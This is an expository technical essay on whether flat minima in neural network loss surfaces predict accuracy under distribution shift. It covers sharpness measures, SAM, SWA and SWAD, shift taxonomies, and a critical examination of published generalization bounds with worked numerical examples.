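# Do flat minima predict performance under distribution shift?

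## Sharpness, distribution shift and what it means to predict

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a numerical measure of error, on a set of examples. Modern networks have so many weights that very different settings can reach almost the same training loss but perform quite differently on new data. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that the shape of the loss around a solution helps predict which settings will do better on new data. A solution is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if the loss rises quickly.

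Most of that research dealt with in-distribution data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source, such as drawings for a classifier trained on photographs, or pictures from a wildlife camera in a new location. Some researchers hold that flat solutions keep more of their accuracy under such a change. Others have measured sharpness across many models and found that it predicts OOD accuracy poorly, and that sharper models sometimes have higher OOD accuracy. The two groups do not always mean the same thing by "sharp", "shift" or "predict".

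### The loss surface and its sharpness

Let L(w) be the average loss over the training examples, where w is the list of all the weights. The loss surface is L as a function of w. With only two weights, one could draw it as a landscape, with the weights as map coordinates and the loss as height. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the weights to make L(w) small, regardless of the loss at nearby weights.

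Sharpness describes the terrain, and Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, set out the two usual ways to measure it. Average-case sharpness adds random noise δ to the weights and takes the expected rise in loss:

S_avg(w) = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w), with δ drawn from a Gaussian of standard deviation ρ in each weight.

Worst-case sharpness takes the largest rise anywhere within a ball of radius ρ:

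S_max(w) = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

For a small radius, S_avg and S_max can both be approximated using derivatives of the loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss at w and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Then L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ. Under random noise the gradient term averages to zero, so S_avg ≈ (ρ²/2)·tr(H), where the trace tr(H) is the sum of the curvature over all directions. At a minimum the gradient is zero and the loss rises most in the direction of greatest curvature, so S_max ≈ (ρ²/2)·λ_max(H), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue.

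The two measures can rank minima differently. A minimum with curvatures 5, 0 and 0 has a smaller trace than one with curvatures 2, 2 and 2, but a larger top eigenvalue. The measures differ more away from a minimum, where the gradient term dominates the worst case and S_max ≈ ρ‖g‖, which measures slope rather than curvature. This situation is common because, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, people often stop training ImageNet models well before the training error reaches zero.

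### The rescaling problem and its repair

Ordinary sharpness has a defect, which is that it can change even when the function a network computes stays the same. Suppose the two-weight network f(x) = u·v·x is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1 with the loss ½(uv − 1)². Any pair with uv = 1 fits perfectly. Replacing (u, v) by (au, v/a) for any positive a leaves the product unchanged, so the network computes the same function for every input. The Hessian at such a minimum has v² and u² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places. Its trace is u² + v², and because its determinant is zero, its largest eigenvalue is also u² + v². After the replacement, that eigenvalue becomes a²u² + v²/a², which depends on a.

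| Weights (u, v) | Function | Trace and largest eigenvalue | Ordinary sharpness, small ρ | Adaptive sharpness, small ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | f(x) = x | 2 | ρ² | ρ² |
| (3, 1/3) | f(x) = x | 9.11 | 4.56ρ² | ρ² |
| (10, 1/10) | f(x) = x | 100.01 | 50.0ρ² | ρ² |

The same thing happens in real networks. Many of them use the ReLU activation, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. One can therefore scale up one layer and scale down the next by the same factor without changing the network's output. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, such rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. They also showed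 that an older definition of flatness, the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum, is infinite for every minimum of such a network. In deeper networks, one can scale every layer as long as the factors multiply to one (*Rényi Sharpness*, 2025).

An ordinary sharpness value cannot by itself determine accuracy on any test set, shifted or not, because the same function can have many sharpness values while its accuracy stays the same. Sharpness and accuracy could still be correlated among the networks that training produces, since training does not pick the scale a at random.

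Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, proposed the repair now in general use. Adaptive sharpness measures each weight's perturbation relative to the size of that weight:

max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ, where the division goes weight by weight.

A weight of 3 can then move nine times as far as a weight of 1/3. For small ρ, the Hessian entry for weights i and j is multiplied by |w_i||w_j|. In the two-weight network this turns the Hessian into a matrix of ones for every a, so the last column of the table is constant. Kwon and colleagues proved more generally that any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss function unchanged also leaves adaptive sharpness unchanged.

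Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's output scores. Once the classifier gets every training example right, multiplying those scores by a large factor makes it more confident and shrinks both the loss and the adaptive sharpness toward zero, without changing the predicted classes. For this reason Andriushchenko and colleagues report adaptive sharpness both with and without dividing the scores by their spread. Invariance to weight rescaling also doesn't single out one correct measure. Several measures have this property, and *Rényi Sharpness* notes that they can still differ in how well they track performance on new data.

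### Two ways of reaching flat solutions

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) puts worst-case sharpness directly into the training objective. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, replaced the training loss with the worst loss nearby and added the usual penalty on large weights:

min over w of [ max L(w + ε) over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ ] + λ‖w‖².

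The bracket equals L(w) + S_max(w), so SAM trades height against steepness. Solving the inner maximum exactly at every step would cost too much, and SAM approximates it with two moves:

1. Climb: compute the gradient g at the current weights and set ε = ρ·g/‖g‖, a step of length ρ straight uphill.
2. Descend: compute the gradient at w + ε, then apply it to the original weights, w ← w − η·∇L(w + ε), where η is the learning rate (the weight penalty adds its own small term).

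In sharpness-aware minimization, the ascent step finds a perturbation ε to the weights w by treating the loss as locally linear. The descent step ignores how ε changes with w. When Foret and colleagues included the missing term in an initial experiment, performance unexpectedly got worse. They found a radius of 0.05 to be a solid default. Each update needs two gradient computations instead of the usual one.

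Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages weights saved during training and has no sharpness term. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, start from a network that has already trained for most or all of its normal schedule. They keep training with a learning rate that stays constant or repeatedly drops and jumps back up, so the weights keep moving through the low-loss region instead of settling. They save the weights at each epoch (one pass through the data) or at the low point of each learning-rate cycle, and use the plain mean of the saved weights as the final model. Networks with batch normalization, which rescales internal signals using running statistics, need one more pass over the data to compute those statistics for the averaged weights.

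In their plots, the saved copies lie near the edge of a region of good solutions and their average lies closer to the middle, which may explain why averaging helps. They also observed that the SWA solution was flatter than an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they had to move further from the SWA solution to raise the error by the same amount. A later variant, SWAD, averages after every training step within a window that it chooses using the validation loss.

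### Two kinds of shift

"Out of distribution" covers changes that have little in common. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides them into two kinds. The division assumes that some features of an input determine its label while others merely accompany it. For example, an airplane's color doesn't make it an airplane, and neither does being in the air. In both kinds of shift, the accompanying features cause the trouble.

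In diversity shift, the test data contain features that never occur in training, or the other way round. For example, a network might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then have to classify sketches. In correlation shift, the same features occur in the training and test data, but their relation to the labels changes. The standard example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. Color is consistently correlated with the label during training, but the correlation reverses at test time, so a network that relies on color gets most answers wrong.

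Let p and q be the training and test distributions over an accompanying feature z, with label y. The definitions of Ye and colleagues are:

Diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features that occur in only one of the two distributions.

Correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over features that occur in both.

Each lies between 0 and 1, and the square root gives rare features little weight. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of additive models, adopts the same division and relates diversity shift to the older idea of covariate shift, where the inputs change but the labels given the inputs do not.

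The distinction matters for sharpness because a sharpness measurement uses only the training data. In Colored MNIST's training data, color is an excellent cue for the label, and it is not obvious that you could tell from the loss surface that this cue will fail under the shift.

### The test sets

Much of the evidence for flatness comes from domain generalization, in which a model trains on several source domains and is tested on a target domain it has never seen. The usual protocol is DomainBed, from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). They hold out one domain, train on the rest, and repeat this with each domain as the target. They try 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and target, and run the whole study three times with new random choices. Under this protocol, plain empirical risk minimization (ERM) matched or beat the algorithms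 designed for the problem, so it became the baseline for later work.

They also insisted that every method state how it chooses among its own models. A method can use validation data from the training domains or look at the target domain, which DomainBed permits only as an "oracle" for comparison. This choice can outweigh other differences between methods. On the Colored MNIST domain where the relation between color and label flips, invariant risk minimization scored 10.1% with training-domain validation and 65.2% with the oracle.

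Studies of flatness repeatedly use five DomainBed datasets. Other studies take models trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and evaluate them on datasets used only for testing. The table includes Ye and colleagues' shift estimates where available.

| Test set | What changes | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style: photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
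| VLCS | The photo collection the images come from | – | – |
| OfficeHome | Style: art, clipart, product shots, real photos | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| TerraIncognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Style | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions of objects, such as paintings and toys | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings in place of photos | – | – |
| ImageNet-A | Real photos that earlier networks got wrong | 0.02 | 0.06 |
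| ImageNet-C | Artificial damage such as noise and blur | – | – |

These estimates are rough. Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training images from test images, then compare densities in the learned features. For one medical dataset, the method returned a diversity shift of 1.07, above the theoretical maximum, with an error of 0.80. It also classes PACS as almost pure diversity shift and ImageNet-R as mostly correlation shift, although both involve changes of style. The contrast between PACS and Colored MNIST (0.00 and 0.55) is clear enough, but finer comparisons probably should not carry much weight.

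For language, the main test is HANS. Models first learn from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. HANS then tests them on pairs in which shared words are misleading. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "the lawyer thanked the judge". A model that relies on word overlap will do well on MNLI but badly on HANS.

### Three claims about flatness

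Results on HANS also show why a predictor would be useful. Andriushchenko and colleagues worked with copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed of their MNLI training. The copies scored almost the same on MNLI, but their accuracy on one part of HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. Someone without HANS data could not have used the ordinary test scores to choose among them. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists flatness among the properties that researchers examine in this situation, when no test data exist.

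"Flatness predicts OOD accuracy" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

**The ranking claim** is that, across a pool of models, the flatter ones have higher OOD accuracy. Testing it requires many models trained with different settings, a sharpness value for each on the same training examples, and a measure of how well the ranking by flatness agrees with the ranking by OOD accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues call this claim the strong hypothesis. They compare only models of the same architecture because different architectures have different loss surfaces.

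**The sufficiency claim** is the weaker claim that the flattest models do well, though some sharp ones may do well too. A handful of very flat models with poor OOD accuracy would refute it, whatever the overall correlation between flatness and OOD accuracy.

**The intervention claim** is that making a given model flatter improves it. Testing this requires comparing training with and without a method such as SAM, with equal tuning and compute. Foret and colleagues, for example, trained their ordinary runs for twice as many epochs because each SAM step takes twice the computation. A gain under these conditions shows only that the method works. Attributing the gain to flatness also requires ruling out the method's other effects. SWA, for example, also approximates an ensemble of several networks.

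Training for flatness can improve performance under distribution shift even when sharpness does not reliably rank models by that performance. For example, SAM might raise every model's score by one point, while differences in learning rate spread the same models' scores over twenty points.

For the ranking claim the standard statistic is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of models. A pair is concordant if the sharper model also has the higher error, and discordant if it has the lower error. With n models and no ties, in the form given by *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024),

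τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The result runs from −1 to 1. When the comparison is with error, as here, a positive τ favors flatness; when it is with accuracy, the sign reverses. Here are four invented models and two invented test sets:

| Model | Sharpness | Error on test set 1 | Error on test set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 25% | 20% |
| B | 0.2 | 20% | 40% |
| C | 0.3 | 30% | 35% |
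| D | 0.4 | 35% | 30% |

Four models make six pairs. On test set 1, only the pair A–B is discordant, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. On test set 2, the three pairs that include A are concordant and the other three are discordant, so τ = 0. Yet A, the flattest model, ranks first on test set 2 and second on test set 1, so choosing the flattest model works better on the test set where the correlation is zero.

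A high τ does not establish a cause either. *ASAM* (Kwon and colleagues) compared sharpness with the generalization gap, the difference between test and training performance on in-distribution data, and found τ = 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness. This is good evidence for the adaptive correction in that setting, but the models differed in batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout, and any of these could change both sharpness and the gap without one affecting the other. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical measure that captures a network's depth and is otherwise random. This measure would reach τ = 0.362 across the paper's pool of models, but its score fell to 0.11 when averaged over comparisons between models that differed in only one setting.

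## The argument that flat minima should survive a change of distribution

New data define a new loss surface over the same weights. Its minima usually lie near those of the training surface but not exactly on them, so weights that minimize the training loss are slightly off the minimum for the new data. This displacement barely raises the loss on the new data if the basin is wide, but can raise it substantially if the basin is narrow.

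Izmailov and colleagues used this picture to explain why averaged weights do better on ordinary test data, where the two surfaces differ only because the samples differ. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) applied it to domain generalization. They conjectured that flat minima would have a larger advantage there, because a new domain should move the surface further than a new sample does.

### The displacement picture in numbers

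Suppose a model has a single weight w and a training loss of ½hw², where h is the curvature. The test loss has the same shape, but its minimum is at s instead of zero, so it equals ½h(w − s)². At the trained weight, w = 0, the test loss is ½hs². With s = 0.1, this is 0.005 for a curvature of 1 and 0.5 for a curvature of 100. Tripling the shift multiplies both losses by nine, which widens the gap between them from 0.495 to 4.455. In this model, flatness matters more as the shift grows.

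With many weights, the displacement is a vector s and the loss increases by ½sᵀHs, which depends on the direction of s as well as its length. For a given length, the average increase over all directions depends on the trace of H and the worst increase on its largest eigenvalue, as with the two measures of sharpness. For the earlier minimum with curvatures 5, 0, 0, a displacement of length 1 raises the loss by 0.83 on average and by 2.5 in the worst direction. For the one with curvatures 2, 2, 2, it raises the loss by 1.0 in every direction. Which minimum is safer depends on the direction of the displacement, and it may not be possible to infer that from the training data.

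The picture also relies on the unstated assumption that the shift moves both minima equally far. If the flat minimum (h = 1) moves by 2 and the sharp one (h = 100) moves by 0.1, the loss rises by 2.0 for the flat one and only 0.5 for the sharp one. The flat minimum keeps its advantage as long as it moves less than ten times as far as the sharp one, where ten is the square root of the ratio of curvatures.

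Some shifts move flat minima further than sharp ones. Suppose the new data tilt the loss surface by adding the same slope g everywhere. The minimum then moves by g/h, and the loss at the trained weight is g²/(2h) above the new minimum. With g = 1, the flat minimum moves by 1 and the loss is 0.5 above the new minimum, while the sharp minimum moves by 0.01 and the loss is 0.005 above. These increases in loss are the same as in the original example, but with the two minima exchanged. I know of no general reason why a change of photographs should push the loss sideways rather than tilt it, and real shifts probably do some of both.

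The premise fails for the two-weight network from the previous section, f(x) = u·v·x. Training on x = 1, y = 1 can lead to any pair of weights with uv = 1. If the test example is x = 1, y = 1.1, every trained pair still predicts 1, so its test loss is ½ × 0.1² = 0.005.

| Weights (u, v) | Largest curvature | Distance to the nearest test minimum | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | about 0.07 | 0.005 |
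| (3, 1/3) | 9.11 | about 0.033 | 0.005 |
| (10, 1/10) | 100.01 | about 0.010 | 0.005 |

A sharper copy's minimum moves less, and the greater sharpness and smaller movement cancel because the copies all compute the same function. Adaptive sharpness handles this case correctly, but Cha and colleagues formalize the argument with plain distances between weights.

They do offer some direct evidence about displacement in real networks. For PACS, they took three checkpoints from one training run and plotted the loss over the plane through them, separately for the training domains and the held-out domain. The checkpoints lay near the edge of the low-loss region of the training surface, while their average lay near the center on both surfaces. On that plane, the low-loss regions overlap well. But the plane covers only two of about 23 million directions, and all the points come from a single run,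 so the plots can't show whether separately trained flat and sharp networks move equally far.

### The theorems of Cha and colleagues

Cha and colleagues also give the argument a formal version. Take I training domains D₁, …, D_I with n examples each, so m = nI examples in all, and a target domain T. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and one rule gives the correct label of every input in every domain. Write L(w) for the average training loss and L_T(w) for the expected loss on the target. By their Theorem 1, with probability at least 1 − α over the training sample, all weights w satisfy

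L_T(w) < max L(w + δ) + (1/2I)·Σ Div(D_i, T) + C, with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

The maximum is the worst neighboring loss, which is also what SAM tries to minimize.

Div measures how much two domains differ. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to any one set of inputs. It is 0 for identical domains and 2 for domains with no inputs in common.

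C allows for the finite sample:

C = max over k of √[(v_k·ln(m/v_k) + ln(N/α))/m], where N = (diameter of the weight space/ρ)^d.

Here d is the number of weights and N is the number of small balls that cover the weight space. The VC dimension v_k is the largest number of examples that the networks in ball k can label in every possible way.

The maximum over neighbors comes from a covering argument. The proof covers the weight space with N balls of radius ρ/2 and marks the point in each ball where the expected loss on the training domains is highest. With high probability, the expected loss at every marked point exceeds the training loss there by at most C. Any w shares a ball with a marked point, which lies within ρ of w and has at least as high an expected loss. The expected loss at w is therefore at most C plus the marked point's training loss, and so at most C plus the highest training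 loss within ρ of w. Moving from the training domains to the target adds at most half the divergence to this bound, because a change of distribution cannot change the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 by more than that.

Theorem 2 concerns the weights ŵ that minimize the worst neighboring loss:

L_T(ŵ) − min L_T ≤ [max L(ŵ + δ) − min L] + (1/I)·Σ Div(D_i, T) + C′,

where C′ collects the allowances for the finite sample. The bracket is the price of insisting on flatness. If some wide basin is about as deep as the deepest point of the training surface, the price is close to zero. The divergence counts double here because the proof crosses from the training domains to the target and back.

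Cha and colleagues conclude that searching for flat minima should improve performance on unseen domains. But SWAD does not minimize the worst neighboring loss, and they describe it as a heuristic that is not guaranteed to find flat minima. The theorems are also more relevant to the sufficiency claim than to the ranking claim. If the upper bound were low, a flat network with low training loss would be guaranteed to do well on the target. A sharp network would lack that guarantee but could do just as well.

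### How large the terms are

The bound is informative only if it is below 1, the highest possible loss. Cha and colleagues used ResNet-50 in their experiments, an image network with about 23 million weights. PACS has 9,991 images in four domains. Using three domains and holding back a fifth of their images for validation leaves about 6,000 training images. Suppose the weight space is ten times as wide as ρ. Then ln N is 23 million × ln 10, or about 53 million. Dividing by 6,000 and taking the square root gives a C of about 94, even without the VC part.

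The version in Cha and colleagues' appendix has 2m instead of m in the denominator, which lowers C to about 66. Even with DomainNet's roughly 390,000 training images, the main version gives a C of about 12. Bringing C below 1 at this ratio would take more than 53 million images. The ratio of ten is also generous, because at SAM's usual radius of 0.05 it would make the whole weight space only 0.5 across.

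The divergence term is large too. Ye and colleagues roughly estimated the diversity shift of PACS at 0.81, and their measure includes only part of the difference that Div includes. If the estimate is about right, the divergence term alone accounts for at least 0.81 of the available 1.

Cha and colleagues discuss a related flaw. As ρ shrinks to zero, the worst neighboring loss becomes the ordinary training loss, so C should approach the allowance for ordinary training. Instead C grows without limit because N does. They attribute this to the union bound, the step in the proof that adds up the chances of failure in all N balls, and don't think it counts against training for flatness. They also note that the bound of Foret and colleagues behaves the same way.

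That defense has some merit, because a bound can be numerically useless and still identify a quantity that matters. For a fixed architecture, dataset and radius, C and the divergence are the same for every trained network, so the bound ranks networks by their worst neighboring loss. But that ranking is the same for every target domain, so the bound cannot explain a case where one network does better on cartoons and another on sketches.

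### Flatness and shift in separate terms

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, which is that the flatness term and the divergence term do not interact. The divergence depends on the domains and not on the weights, so extra flatness lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large, small or absent.

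For example, suppose two networks have worst neighboring losses of 0.1 and 0.3. Ignoring C, their bounds are 0.1 and 0.3 without a shift, and 0.7 and 0.9 with a divergence term of 0.6. The flat network's advantage is 0.2 in both cases. In the displacement picture, curvature multiplies the squared displacement, so the advantage grows with the shift. The theorem adds the divergence term instead, so it does not support the conjecture that flatness matters more under shift than without it.

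The last step of the proof bounds the target loss by the expected loss on the training domains plus half the divergence. Anything that lowers the expected loss on the training domains therefore lowers the bound, whether or not it flattens the minimum. Yet in the PACS experiments of Cha and colleagues, CutMix, which trains on images pasted together from pieces of others, raised accuracy on the training domains by 1.0 point and lowered it on the held-out domain by 1.5. The theorem is far too loose for this result to contradict it, but the result does show that doing better on the training domains is not enough to ensure doing better on a new one.

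The theorem also assumes a single labeling rule, so it doesn't cover changes in how labels depend on inputs. Cha and colleagues note that a term for differing rules could be added. That term would describe the domains, so flatness would not reduce it either. Ramé and colleagues instead attribute the success of weight averaging to reduced variance. In their analysis, variance grows with diversity shift.

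A different measure of distance does not remove the difficulty. Div takes its maximum value of 2 whenever two domains share no inputs, however similar their inputs are. This happens, for example, if training inputs are numbers between 0 and 0.05, between 0.1 and 0.15, and so on, and the shift adds 0.05 to each. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In this example it is only 0.05.

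For a network that moves from a source domain S to a target T without retraining, their bound has the form

L_T(w) ≤ L_S(w) + S_max(w) + O(W(S, T)) + a sampling term,

where W is the Wasserstein distance. Sharpness and shift are again separate terms. The sharpness here is also that of the loss on the target domain, so computing it would require labeled target data, which nobody has when choosing a model in advance.

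Another weakness of the bound is that it holds without the sharpness term. Schapiro and Zhao assume that the loss changes at a limited rate as the input or the label changes. This assumption alone implies that the target loss exceeds the source loss by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance. Since sharpness is never negative, adding it can only loosen the bound, and a flatter network has a lower bound only because this unnecessary term is included.

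Schapiro and Zhao also prove a bound for gradual domain adaptation, in which a network adapts to a chain of unlabeled intermediate domains by retraining on its own predicted labels at each step. The bound includes the average sharpness along the chain. They acknowledge that it is asymptotically no better than an earlier bound without sharpness, and somewhat looser otherwise. They take this as further evidence of a gap between the theory of SAM and its performance. They suggest that analyzing the particular solutions SAM finds might give a tighter bound, since their proof covers every network in the class.

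### Letting a flat model absorb small shifts

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, try to connect flatness and shift directly. They divide the space of labeled examples into K cells. A network is robust with constant ε if, within each cell, the loss on any example differs from the loss on a training example by at most ε. With n training examples and a maximum loss of M, their first theorem gives

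L_T(w) ≤ L(w) + M·D + 2ε + 3M·√[(2K·ln 2 + 2·ln(2/α))/n].

D is the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between the share of training examples and the share of target examples in each cell. It rises when examples move between cells, but not when they move within one. In the example above, cells of width 0.1 starting at zero would each contain a block of training inputs and the shifted copy of that block. If the labels stay the same, D would be zero even though the two domains have no input in common. Such a shift can raise the loss by at most ε, which depends on the network.

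The cells divide examples by label as well as input, so the bound also covers changes in how labels depend on inputs. If the label of an input changes, the example can move to another cell and add to D.

For any fixed set of cells, though, flatness and shift are still in separate terms, so the objection of Ramé and colleagues applies again. The two interact through the choice of cells. A network whose loss varies slowly can have wider cells for the same ε, so more of the shift stays within cells. This seems a fair account of small changes, such as slightly darker photographs. It helps less with a change from photographs to sketches, where few test images would share a cell with a training image unless the cells were very wide. D can reach 2, so if a shift moves everything to new cells, the shift term can be up to twice the maximum loss.

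The second theorem brings in sharpness, which Zou and colleagues define as κ = ‖w‖²·tr(H), the Hessian trace times the squared length of the weight vector. Let r limit the distance, within any cell, from the training example with the highest loss to the nearest point where the loss is lowest. Let B limit how fast the second derivatives of the loss change as the input moves. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the network widens, the theorem gives

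ε ≤ (r²/2)·(n′κ + 4Br/3),

where n′ is a number no larger than n. The leading part has the form of the displacement formula, half a curvature times a squared distance. But the displacement is now a movement of the input instead of the weights.

The step from weights to inputs assumes a network whose output is a sum of ReLU units with weights w, where each unit responds to the input through its own fixed random vector. The curvature of the loss with respect to the input depends on ‖w‖², while the curvature with respect to w depends on how strongly the units respond. If they respond strongly enough, multiplying the curvature with respect to w by ‖w‖² gives an upper limit on the curvature with respect to the input. The factor ‖w‖² also avoids the rescaling problem, because doubling the output weights and halving the units' responses leaves κ unchanged.

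### How far the assumptions carry

Training changes only the output weights of this network, so the random first layer never learns to respond to shape instead of color, or the reverse. In an image network whose layers are all trained, such learning may determine much of what happens under a shift. Zou and colleagues give similar results for ridge regression and for a simple two-layer linear network, and they report that flatter networks did better on rotated digits. They write that the field still needs a unified theorem that covers general classes of functions with fewer assumptions.

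The smoothness assumption fits ReLU networks badly. It requires the second derivatives of the loss to change gradually as the input moves within each cell. But the proof's formula for these derivatives contains an indicator for each hidden unit, equal to 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise, so the derivatives can jump where a unit turns on. To rule out jumps, each cell would have to lie on one side of every such boundary. Twenty units acting on ten inputs generally cut the input space into 524,288 regions, and the theorem is meant for networks with many more units than inputs. Real data may reach only a small fraction of these regions, which would reduce the number of cells needed.

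The last term of the bound grows with the number of cells. It falls below M only if there are more than about 12.5 training examples per cell. With 524,288 cells, this would take about 6.5 million examples. Using fewer cells would reduce the term, but the cells would be wider, which raises r and makes a unit more likely to switch inside a cell.

Even the toy experiment of Zou and colleagues does not meet this condition. They generated inputs of 200 numbers, half of them related to the label and half to a second attribute that agreed with the label in 90% of the training data. With n = 500 and K = 1,000, the last term is about 5M, five times the maximum loss. To get it below M at 95% confidence, they could have used at most 34 cells. Their bound behaves better than the older one they compare it with. It stays constant as the network grows, while the older bound rises, and it responds to the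 strength of the shift while remaining tighter than the older bound.

The number n′ weakens the link to sharpness. The constant ε depends on the worst cell, whereas κ averages curvature over all training examples. n′ is close to 1 when the examples have similar curvature, but close to n when one example accounts for nearly all of it, and then a network that looks flat on average could still have a large ε. The inequality also holds only with a probability that depends on the length of the inputs. In high dimensions, the theorem's formula gives a probability of about 0.20 when the squared length equals the dimension, and about 0.75 when it is ten times as large. A separate corollary avoids this by averaging over the data and the random vectors, but it needs further assumptions.

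Ridge regression is the clearest case in which the whole argument can be followed. It fits a linear model with weights θ and adds a penalty of (β/2)‖θ‖². For n examples with inputs in the matrix X, Zou and colleagues show that

κ = ‖θ‖²·tr(XᵀX/n + βI),

which falls as β becomes large, and that κ limits ε up to a constant and a smaller term. The Hessian trace itself rises with β. Only the shrinking factor ‖θ‖² makes the solution count as flatter, so ordinary sharpness would rank these models the other way round.

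Zou and colleagues trained on 50 examples and then rotated the true weights. The test loss peaked near a half turn, and between β = 0 and β = 2 a larger penalty meant a smaller rise in loss. But a penalty also makes the model's predictions smaller, and this alone could produce the result. Suppose the true weights have length 1 and the fitted weights are c times the true ones. The expected squared error is then (1 − c)² before the rotation and (1 + c)² after a half turn. For c = 1 it rises from 0 to 4, and for c = 0.5 from 0.25 to 2.25. For c = 0 it stays at 1. That last model predicts zero for every input, so rotating the true weights can't raise its loss, and it has κ = 0, the flattest value possible. Zou and colleagues noticed part of this problem when they found that, with β above 4, the model fitted poorly and did badly on the original distribution as well as the shifted ones.

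## The evidence from SWAD

These theorems are too loose to show whether flat solutions do better on a new domain, so the case for flatness depends mostly on experiments. Alongside their theorems, Cha and colleagues introduced a training method, Stochastic Weight Averaging Densely (SWAD). They measured how flat its solutions were and tested its accuracy on the five DomainBed datasets.

### How SWAD chooses which weights to average

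Plain SWA starts averaging late in training and saves weights at most once per epoch. Both choices cause problems in domain generalization, where a pretrained network trains on a fairly small dataset. The network soon fits the training images and then overfits, so the validation loss falls quickly and then rises. An average that starts late therefore includes mostly overfitted weights.

Saving once per epoch also gives too few copies of the weights. DomainBed draws 32 images from each training domain at every step, so an epoch on PACS lasts about 62 steps. If the validation loss stayed low for 300 steps, plain SWA would collect about five copies, while saving at every step would collect 300. If the copies were independent points on the edge of a round low-loss region, the mean of five would typically lie 45% of the radius from the center, and the mean of 300 would lie 6% from it. Weights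 from successive steps are far from independent, so the real improvement is smaller.

SWAD keeps the learning rate constant and averages the weights after every step within a window. The validation loss, computed on held-out images from the training domains, determines the window:

1. Check the validation loss at regular intervals. Once a check has a lower loss than the two after it, the window starts at that check.
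2. Take the mean of those three losses and multiply it by a tolerance, which is 1.2 for VLCS and 1.3 for the other datasets. The result is the threshold.
3. Once six checks in a row exceed the threshold, the window ends just before the first of the six.

Here is an invented run with a tolerance of 1.3:

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
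| Validation loss | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Check 3 has a lower loss than checks 4 and 5, so the window starts there. The three losses average 0.41, which gives a threshold of 0.533. The loss exceeds the threshold at check 8 but not at check 9, so the count starts again. It exceeds the threshold at every check from 10 to 15, so the window ends at check 9. Nearly all of the window comes after the lowest validation loss. The tolerance is meant to allow this, because the average should include points from all around the region.

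SWAD needs one gradient per step, while SAM needs two. It also does not use domain labels, although most competing methods do, as *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) points out.

### How flat the solutions were

To measure flatness, Cha and colleagues moved the trained weights a distance γ in each of 100 random directions and averaged the rise in loss. They repeated this at several values of γ. The average rise is a form of average-case sharpness. At a minimum of the loss, it is about (γ²/2d)·tr(H) for small γ, where d is the number of weights. The average over 100 directions is fairly stable, even for a network with 23 million weights. If one direction held all the curvature, the standard error would be about 14% of the mean, and it shrinks as more directions share the curvature.

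The SWAD paper compared the flatness of solutions on PACS for networks trained with ERM, SAM, SWA and SWAD. SAM and SWA gave flatter solutions than ERM on average, and SWAD gave the flattest in every comparison.

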